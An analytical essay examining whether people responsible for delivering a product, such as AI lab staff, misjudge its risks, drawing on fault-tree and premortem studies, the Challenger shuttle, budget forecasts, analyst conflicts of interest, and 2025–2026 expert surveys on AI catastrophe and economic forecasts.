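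Suppose the students had completely ignored the missing causes and divided the 100 failures among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before. The battery's share would then have risen from 26.4% to 43.2% (26.4/61.1), which is the share they actually gave it. The table gives the same calculation for "all other problems".

| Group | Branches removed | Share if they ignored the removed causes | Share they gave | Share if they allowed for them fully |
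|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, closed about a third of the gap between ignoring the missing causes and allowing for them fully, while students with the same tree closed almost none of it. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so their apparent advantage could be due to chance. Even if the advantage is real, the mechanics with the shorter tree still gave about half the figure that colleagues with the full tree gave. That benchmark is itself based on mechanics' estimates, not on how often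 cars fail for each reason.

None of the participants in this experiment were trying to sell a car or please a boss. The mechanics overlooked ignition faults because the diagram left them out, and an independent reviewer who works from a lab's own list of risks could make the same mistake. If a lab's list is incomplete, bringing in people without delivery targets may therefore add few of the missing risks unless they write their own list first.

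A more charitable explanation is also possible: people might reasonably trust a professional-looking diagram to include the main causes, or be unsure which branch a particular fault belongs to. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested these two possibilities, called credibility and ambiguity, alongside availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come easily to mind. If credibility is the main cause, readers of an AI lab's risk report might do better once warned not to trust its categories, but if availability is the main cause, a warning won't help much because readers still won't be able to think of what is missing.

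A shorter list of failure modes may also lower people's forecasts of overall risk. The best experimental support for this comes from a second study by Slovic and colleagues, in which people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

The same mechanism can push estimates up. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. They cite recombinant DNA researchers, who combine genetic material from different organisms. These researchers publicly raised the remote risk that new organisms might cause contamination, and soon regretted it as public speculation grew. An alignment researcher who spends every day describing ways AI could go wrong will have a long list of failure modes, and may overestimate the chance of each one. A longer list therefore helps researchers find dangers but doesn't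 guarantee that they estimate the probabilities better.

### Near misses

People can also discover failure modes by noticing near misses. Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA had seen damage to rocket seals on shuttle flights that returned safely. People who answer only for results have a reason to count such flights as successes.

In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (2000), Markman and Tetlock tested this with 51 psychology students and a simulated stock market. Each student chose between two companies four times, and after each choice watched a graph of both share prices over a year. The chosen share always ended at $50. The other ended at $20, $49.50, $50.50 or $80, so every student had a clear win, a narrow win, a narrow defeat and a clear defeat, in random order.

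The researchers told one group that an interviewer would discuss how well their choices had performed compared with other students'. A second group expected to justify their reasoning and receive a score for its quality, and a third group was anonymous. After each result, students divided an imaginary $1,000 between the same two companies. The average amounts they put into the company they had originally chosen were as follows.

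| Result of first choice | Accountable for results | Accountable for process | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win | $883 | $874 | $849 |
| Narrow win | $793 | $523 | $782 |
| Narrow defeat | $278 | $476 | $365 |
| Clear defeat | $209 | $349 | $303 |

Students who were accountable for results reacted little to how narrowly they had won. After winning by 50 cents, they invested only $90 less than after a clear win, while students who were accountable for their reasoning invested $351 less. The second group's response seems more sensible, because a 50-cent difference between two shares is little reason to prefer either. That group split its money almost evenly after both a narrow win and a narrow loss.

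However, the anonymous students behaved much like those who answered for results, with a reduction of $67. Accountability for process made people more responsive to a near miss, but accountability for results did not make them less responsive. Similarly, in the research on mindsets, people who had no particular reason to deliberate were already fairly optimistic. The students' behavior also suggests that removing delivery targets alone would not make a lab's staff learn more from near misses.

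The students' written thoughts show a slightly different pattern. Judges rated how far each student dwelt on what had nearly happened, rather than just comparing it with the actual result. One student who dwelt on it wrote, "I had a real scare with this one. My stock almost tanked." On a scale from 1 to 7, students accountable for process averaged 6.2, anonymous students 5.1 and students accountable for results 4.1. Students accountable for results could see that they had nearly lost, but they dwelt on it less, as critics of the labs would expect. The groups did not differ reliably in how many alternatives they thought of.

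An earlier study by Markman and Tetlock, with another 51 students, produced the same general pattern. But these experiments were small and used imaginary money. The students were accountable for a choice whose success they could not influence, whereas lab staff can fix a model after a near miss. Staff also have to recognise the near miss, which a graph made obvious to the students.

Other experiments suggest that accountability for results can narrow attention. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, the paper on the ten-month tournament, cites work in which this kind of accountability made people less attentive and less motivated to understand a problem.

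### Imagining that the project has failed

If people find it hard to think of failures while they are planning, it might help to tell them that the failure has already happened. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this exercise a premortem. *Performing a Project Premortem* explains that the team assumes the project has failed and asks what did go wrong, whereas in an ordinary review a manager asks the team what might go wrong. Members write down their reasons separately, then take turns reading one aloud, starting with the project manager.

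In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all have been trivial. Advocates often say that imagining a failure in this way makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. Klein's 2007 article attributes the figure to the study and says that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the study measured only how many reasons people gave.

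Later studies have tested premortems on actual plans. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. According to Collins, a premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and the study didn't show whether the plan would have worked.

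The most relevant experiment is by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), because its 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers and it measured the quality of their ideas. The researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, rated every risk for creativity and plausibility.

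Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both measures. The scenario came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners had missed, and the premortem teams were more likely to identify those too. This is much better evidence than the 30% figure. It shows that changing the question can widen the range of plausible failures professionals think of. But the participants were assessing somebody else's plan in a training exercise, so the experiment doesn't show that a premortem works on people whose reputations depend on a project. Also, the torpedo's problems had already happened, whereas no panel can check a list of AI failures in the same way until much later.

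Premortems can also lead people to blame imagined failures on causes outside their control, which could matter a great deal for AI labs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made participants less confident, especially compared with imagining success, and more likely to blame their imagined failures on causes such as bad luck or the weather instead of their own skill or effort. Participants who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to take steps to improve their results.

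Staff who imagine an AI catastrophe might similarly blame reckless users, a foreign competitor or a slow regulator, and overlook a flaw in their own training methods. Their list could be long and still omit the failure modes they are best placed to fix. This extrapolates from people who were mostly predicting sports results, and the external causes could be the real danger. Still, a simple count of failure modes, like the count of reasons behind the 30% figure, could miss the narrowing that a premortem is supposed to cure.

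It is also unclear whether premortems help people imagine new failures or just mention ones they already had in mind. Klein describes a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent team member said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise was useful because it gave people permission to speak, and there is no sign that anyone's imagination had been too narrow. Researchers would have to collect private lists of failure modes from an AI lab's staff before a premortem, and compare them with what the staff said during it, to find out which happens there.

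## How have in-house forecasts fared in other industries?

Other industries have records of forecasts that people made about rockets, national budgets and company shares as part of their jobs. In several cases, people with different stakes judged the same thing, so we can compare their forecasts. However, nobody assigned these forecasters to their jobs at random, so selection could explain part of any difference.

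### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

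The engineers were also responsible for the product, but they did not share the managers' optimism. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about AI labs, that responsibility for a product always makes people underrate its dangers. Managers may have felt more pressure because they answered for the launch schedule and the budget, while engineers answered for whether particular parts worked.

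Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines are more detailed.

| Source of estimate | Chance of failure due to the engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Among the engineers, those who worked for the manufacturer gave the lowest risk estimate, about 33 times lower than that of the engineers at Marshall. The independent engineer gave the highest. We would expect this ordering if accountability for delivery lowers risk estimates. But Feynman collected some of these figures in informal interviews, and each may represent only a few people.

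The estimates also came from different methods. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

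The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster could not have settled whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79% chance of completing all 24 safely. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. Those successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', whereas the loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

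The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. Decades later, NASA analysts used lessons from 30 years of flights to estimate the early risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, collectSPACE reported. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did, so either it was lucky or the analysts' figures are somewhat too high. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the Challenger accident and the loss of Columbia in 2003 made those causes obvious. The engineers' closeness to the machine seems to have made them more realistic than their managers, but their risk estimates still appear to have been too low by a factor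 of about ten.

### How small departures came to look normal

Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government that NASA was reliable and so keep its funding, or that they may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so poorly with their engineers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its procedures. After each flight, engineers examined the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. They analysed any damage, tried to fix it and formally accepted the remaining risk. Each review compared new damage with what earlier reviews had accepted, so the standard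 slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Feynman compared NASA's reliance on past successes to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejected the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as writing that the analysis of damage and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

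Feynman's account of the engines describes how NASA's standards slipped. Under its original rule, an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. The agency later applied the rule to individual parts. When inspectors found cracks in some turbine blades, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which anyone had found a crack by then. It also argued that a cracked blade counted as a failure only if it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

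Standards can slip in this way even if nobody wants a low estimate, although a tight schedule gives people a reason to accept a small departure instead of stopping. This process alone doesn't explain why managers and engineers in the same organisation disagreed by a factor of 1,000. But according to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government patient safety website, Vaughan also found that knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation. That could explain the gap, and it is close to Feynman's point about poor communication.

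NASA's flight software was an exception. A separate group took an adversarial attitude to the developers and tested their programs as a customer would. Feynman saw no sign that standards had slipped there, though managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money. Software is easier to test on the ground than a rocket, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, the case suggests that standards can survive schedule pressure when some people's job is to find faults.

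### Government budgets

Official economic forecasts are better evidence on how bias changes with the length of a forecast. A government that forecasts strong growth and a healthy budget can avoid unpopular spending cuts and tax rises. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared the forecasts of 33 governments, most of them European, with the actual results. On average, they overestimated both economic growth and the budget balance (revenue minus spending).

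| Years ahead | Overestimate of budget balance (% of GDP) | Overestimate of growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Even unbiased forecasters make larger errors over longer periods, but their errors should roughly cancel out over many forecasts. The errors in these official forecasts did not, and the bias grew with each additional year ahead. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The forecasts were also more optimistic during booms, when officials seem to have expected the boom to last.

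Some of the bias may have come from bad luck. Many of the three-year forecasts for European countries covered only 2001 to 2009, so the deep recession at the end of that period could have raised the average error considerably. Politicians may also have spent more than they planned, in which case the original forecasts honestly reflected their plans.

Comparisons with other forecasters help rule out bad luck, since everyone faces the same economy. Frankel cites Ashiya, who found that Japan's official growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were too high by 0.7 percentage points and significantly less accurate than private ones. In the United States, Frendreis and Tatalovich found that the White House forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, which are more independent of the president. But studies of American forecasts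 from the 1960s and 1970s had generally found the official ones unbiased and as accurate as those from the private sector, so working for the government evidently doesn't always make forecasters optimistic.

Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, but Frankel found that this rule worsened the optimistic bias in their official budget forecasts, mainly in booms. For every percentage point by which output exceeded its long-run trend, countries under the rule overestimated their budget balance three years ahead by about another 0.5% of GDP. Averaged over booms and slumps, they were significantly more optimistic than other countries only in forecasts for two years ahead. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* adds that until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries forecast deficits below the 3% limit every year, even while they exceeded it.

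Canada seems to have reacted to a budget target in the opposite way. It underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, when it had a balanced-budget target and stronger institutions to support it. Frankel suggests that Canadian officials may have wanted to reduce the risk of missing the target. They reacted differently from euro governments possibly because those governments could satisfy critics for a while with a forecast that met the limit, whereas Canadian officials worried more about the actual result. If so, a target can make forecasts either too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether people expect to be blamed for the forecast or for the actual deficit.

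Chile tried to protect its forecasts from political pressure. Under budget rules introduced in 2000, one panel of independent experts estimates how far output is from its long-run trend, and another estimates the medium-term price of copper, the country's main export. The government must save more when output and copper prices are above their trends, but it no longer decides what those trends are.

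Chile's official forecasts have been slightly pessimistic. One year ahead, they were too low on average by 0.8 percentage points for growth and by 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance. Frankel credits the panels, but the budget average covers 1977 to 2009, mostly years before the panels existed, so it can't be used to measure their effect. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also made pessimistic budget forecasts on average. Frankel finds that Chile's forecasts, unlike other countries', did not become more optimistic in booms, and Chile saved much of its income from high copper prices between 2003 and 2008. This makes the panels promising, but evidence from one country is weak.

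Frankel also warns that independence does not guarantee unbiased forecasts. Independent analysts can make mistakes, and politicians can manipulate the questions that analysts are given. For example, American politicians wrote expiry dates into tax cuts that they openly intended to extend. The Congressional Budget Office then had to publish a baseline forecast in which the cuts expired and the government lost little revenue.

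### Stock analysts

Investment banks help companies sell shares to the public for the first time, which is called underwriting. They also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. An analyst who criticises a client could cost the bank future fees, and in the 1990s analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. Analysts' pay also depended on their reputation for good advice, so they were accountable for both delivery and accuracy.

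*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Of analysts' 214 recommendations to buy these companies' shares, about half came from the bank that had led the company's share sale and half from other banks. Over the next year, the shares that lead banks' analysts recommended did 5.3% worse on average than those of similar-sized companies, while the shares that other banks' analysts recommended did 13.1% better.

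Michaely and Womack checked whether the underwriters had employed worse analysts by comparing each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. Of the 14 main banks, 12 did better when they recommended companies they had not underwritten. This comparison is stronger than the one between NASA's engineers and managers, because both sets of recommendations came from the same bank.

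The result is also evidence against the idea that insiders forecast better because they know more. An underwriter investigates a company before selling its shares, and the underwriter's analysts often take part. Michaely and Womack found no sign that this knowledge led to better recommendations. *Conflict or Credibility* defends these arrangements by arguing that favourable research by an underwriter's analysts was a credible signal of good inside information. But if that was the arrangements' main effect, the shares these analysts recommended should have done better.

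Earlier work found less difference in numerical forecasts. Dugar and Nathan (1995) found that analysts with banking ties were more optimistic, but their forecasts of company earnings were, on average, as accurate as those of other analysts. Perhaps analysts are more careful with a number that anyone can soon check than with general advice to buy. That explanation is uncertain, because Dechow, Hutton and Sloan later found that underwriters' analysts were significantly more optimistic about earnings too.

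Three things could explain the poor recommendations. Analysts may have knowingly praised weak companies to please clients. They may have taken an inside view and so sincerely believed that their bank's clients were special. Or companies may have chosen banks whose analysts already liked them.

Michaely and Womack thought that deliberate favouritism was the main cause, and 23 of the 26 finance professionals they surveyed agreed. The survey doesn't settle the question, because its only options were conflict of interest and selection, which left out sincere overconfidence. Even so, 10 of the 13 investment bankers chose the explanation that made their own industry look worse.

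Even the outside analysts may have been biased. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a bank may hope to win business from a company that is not yet its client. The gap between underwriters and other banks could therefore understate the effect of banking ties. Outside AI researchers who hope to work for a lab or receive its funding could pose a similar problem.

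### Auditors and private judgement

Records of published forecasts can't easily show whether people believe what they write. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals often do not realise how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. This theory, which they call "moral seduction", concerns auditors, who check a company's accounts but depend on it for business.

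In the first of three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 auditors from the largest American accounting firms judged five cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. The first group also valued the accounts slightly more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

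The effect was small, but the study changed the auditors' circumstances only slightly. They only imagined a client, did not expect to justify their answers to anyone, and had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client might influence them more.

The second experiment tested whether people could set a role aside when they had a reason to be accurate. Its 112 participants were students and members of the public rather than auditors. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each side, and all four read the same information about a company. After the agents had publicly advised their clients, each wrote down an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. An agent earned a $3 bonus if the estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of accounting and finance professors had suggested.

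In their private estimates, sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, while buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Financial incentives had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates. Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win further business from the client. In a third experiment, where every agent received a fixed fee, sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $16.5 million and buyers' agents $11.3 million. The gap did not depend significantly on whether agents had got to know their clients or had never met them.

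These results suggest that even an anonymous survey of lab staff could fail to reveal how their jobs bias their forecasts, and that removing bonuses tied to a launch might not be enough to remove that bias. But the payments in these experiments were only a few dollars, so we can infer little from them about the effect of company shares that could make an employee rich. Even agents who never met their clients were biased, so the cause may have been looking at the company from one side rather than accountability to a client.

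The biases on the two sides almost cancelled out. The midpoint between the two groups' averages was $13.7 million in the second experiment and $13.9 million in the third, both close to the experts' $14 million. A company's staff are mostly on the same side, so averaging their estimates would not cancel out their bias.

### Blame for misses and false alarms

In most of these cases, employers wanted good news. Intelligence agencies are different because their job is to warn of danger, and critics may blame them for too few warnings or too many. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused American agencies of failing to connect the available evidence, and soon afterwards of reading too much into the evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

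In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers use the term "accountability ping-pong" for the way intelligence agencies alternate between missing threats and raising false alarms. An agency blamed for a miss starts giving warnings on weaker evidence. It then raises more false alarms, gets a reputation for crying wolf and goes back to requiring stronger evidence, which makes another miss more likely. Blame therefore changes the balance between the two errors without making the agency better at telling real threats from false ones.

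Suppose, for example, that analysts must decide which foreign governments are unstable, and that half of them are. They score each government on the evidence. The scores are normally distributed within each group, with the same spread, but unstable governments score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. The table shows the results when analysts set a low or a high score as the threshold for a warning.

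| Threshold (standard deviations above the stable average) | Unstable governments they warn about | Stable governments they warn about | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 40% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 60% | 11% | 75% |

Analysts are right three-quarters of the time with either threshold, although they make different mistakes.

Tetlock and Mellers argue that blame can also reduce accuracy by encouraging self-justification and conformity. Agencies may even make their track records harder to check so that critics have less to attack. This argument is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers did not measure the effect. They describe the accuracy curves in their article as speculative and do not report how often agencies gave warnings before and after each scandal.

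A sound prediction may also fail to come true because policymakers act on it, as Tetlock and Mellers note in their review of accountability systems. They mention the Y2K bug, which people feared would disrupt computers in the year 2000, as a possible example that experts still debate. An AI researcher who warns of a flaw in time for colleagues to fix it could likewise seem to have raised a false alarm. Managers who judge staff by how often their warnings come true may therefore penalize the people who gave the most useful ones.

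### Which features carry over to AI labs?

Budget forecasts are the best guide to how bias changes as forecasts look further ahead, but extending the trend beyond three years is risky. Finance ministries forecast familiar quantities and soon learn the results, which may leave them less room for wishful thinking than lab staff have when forecasting AI catastrophes. But a three-year budget forecast directly affects what a government can spend today, while a lab's next release rarely depends on what a researcher expects in 2035. The pressure on long-range AI forecasts could therefore be weaker, even though the uncertainty is greater.

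It is also less clear which forecast an AI lab wants. NASA's managers wanted to hear that the shuttle was safe, and underwriters wanted companies to look attractive. But people who predict that AI will soon be dangerous usually also predict that it will be powerful, which may appeal to investors and potential recruits. Alignment teams may therefore be more like an intelligence agency that has just missed an attack, with more reason to overstate a threat than to play it down.

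The normalisation of deviance seems more likely to carry over to AI labs. Labs release new models often, and staff could come to treat each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe. But conditions can change between releases, as they did between shuttle launches. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F, but managers overruled them and Challenger took off at 36°F. A model that is much more capable than its predecessors is also outside the range of past experience.

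Labs also lack NASA's simplest defence against optimism, Ullian's count of failures among thousands of rockets. Outsiders have no past AI catastrophes to count either, so we can't assume that their outside view is better than lab staff's view.

Lab researchers may be more like NASA's engineers than its managers, and the engineers gave much higher estimates of risk. The estimates from Rocketdyne's engineers are a reason not to rely too heavily on this comparison.

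## Do lab staff and outsiders forecast different AI risks?

If AI labs resemble NASA before the Challenger accident, people with a product to deliver should give lower estimates of risk than people without one. Researchers have asked people inside and outside the industry the same questions about AI several times since 2021, so we can look for this gap. However, employees may privately expect something other than what they say, and agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either is right.

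### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer forecasting questions roughly once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts who took part in at least one of these rounds were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

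Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups, and few were statistically significant. When the organisers compared the groups two at a time on questions about AI progress, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of a real difference, because the same people answered many of the questions, so a few unusual respondents could produce several significant results.

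This is evidence against the common belief that AI company employees expect unusually fast progress, although the companies' leaders do predict much faster progress than the typical expert on the panel. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of risk, because the three rounds covered AI's general progress, its use in science and its adoption. For example, the median expert thought that in 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of American work hours. A lab engineer and a professor could agree on both figures and still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

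The wording of one question may also have hidden differences between lab staff and outsiders. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. They first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected, in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that respondents had not given probabilities. A lab employee who is sure that progress will be rapid, but expects other panellists to be slow to admit it, should give a low number. Because everyone was predicting the same panel's verdict, the two groups could give similar answers even if their own views of AI progress differed.

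The panel also offers prizes for accurate forecasts, which makes its members slightly accountable for accuracy. If that offsets a bias from their jobs, the same employees might give different forecasts in a company document.

### Who counts as industry?

Many of the panel's 76 industry respondents may not have been responsible for delivering a frontier model. Only 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Another 21 worked for other leading AI companies or one of the 30 best-funded AI-related companies, or had contributed to a major language model. The remaining 35 were included for other reasons, such as a referral or academic papers they had written before moving to industry.

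The industry group's average can hide what frontier lab staff think, because it also includes other people's forecasts. If the 20 people at the five leading companies put the chance of some disaster at 20% on average, and everyone else on the panel put it at 10%, the industry group would average 12.6%. A 10-percentage-point gap between frontier lab staff and everyone else would then look like a gap of 2.6 points.

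Small samples make even a large gap hard to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report covers 277 experts, of whom 57 came from industry. One question was about the share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of experts answered about 10% or less, and a quarter answered about 50% or more, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the industry average and the average of the other 220 experts is then

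30 × √(1/57 + 1/220) ≈ 4.5 points.

A gap would have to be about 9 points to reach two standard errors. If 15 of the 57 worked for the five leading companies, about the same proportion as in the whole industry group, comparing them with the 220 would require a gap of about 16 points. Answers about catastrophe are usually closer to zero and so less spread out, but any gap between groups would probably be smaller too.

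### Forecasts of catastrophe

The panel turned to catastrophic risk in its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were as follows.

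| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

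The institute's summary gives these medians only for experts as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether industry employees see less danger. But the scenarios separate beliefs about how powerful AI will become from beliefs about how dangerous powerful AI would be, and a job in a lab might push these in opposite directions.

Suppose, for simplicity, that progress must be either slow or rapid. An outsider thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and accepts the median expert's figures for 2100, which are a 10% risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The outsider's overall risk estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. A lab employee thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, but puts the risk at only 4% if progress is rapid and 1.6% if it is slow. The employee's overall estimate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1.6%, which is also 2.8%. The two would give the same answer in a survey about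 overall risk alone, even though the employee considers rapid progress less than half as dangerous as the outsider does.

The panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They expected transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Comparing these expected causes by employer would be a better test of whether lab staff overlook some failure modes than comparing probabilities.

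People can think a serious accident likely and still be optimistic about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the previous round, in which 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Yet superforecasters also gave the highest estimate of the three groups for a deadly or costly accident. A lab employee's enthusiasm for AI is therefore not good evidence that the employee thinks the risks are low.

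Comparing employees in one survey with outsiders in another would also be a mistake, because surveys of experts can produce very different numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts surveyed in late 2025 gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 17 other risks at least a 10% chance each.

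The panel's threshold was much lower for deaths and about the same for money. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives about 16% for all AI causes together. The discrepancy may be partly because the other survey also counted intangible harms, such as damage to democracy. But neither figure depends on who employed the respondents, and the other survey reports its answers only in aggregate.

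### Economic forecasts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made more effort to reach people who build AI, inviting research and engineering staff from companies behind leading models and from highly funded AI start-ups. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 27 of these staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour, so respondents had more reason to think carefully than in a typical questionnaire.

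In most of their analyses, Karger and colleagues combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". The table shows median forecasts of annual US economic growth.

| Forecast | AI experts | Economists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

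The largest gap is between AI experts' and economists' forecasts of economic growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. AI experts forecast 5.3% a year and economists 3.5%, a noticeable difference that compounds to total growth of about 29% versus 19% over five years. But AI experts differed even more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers to the same question ranging from 3.1% to 10%. Karger and colleagues found more generally that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them.

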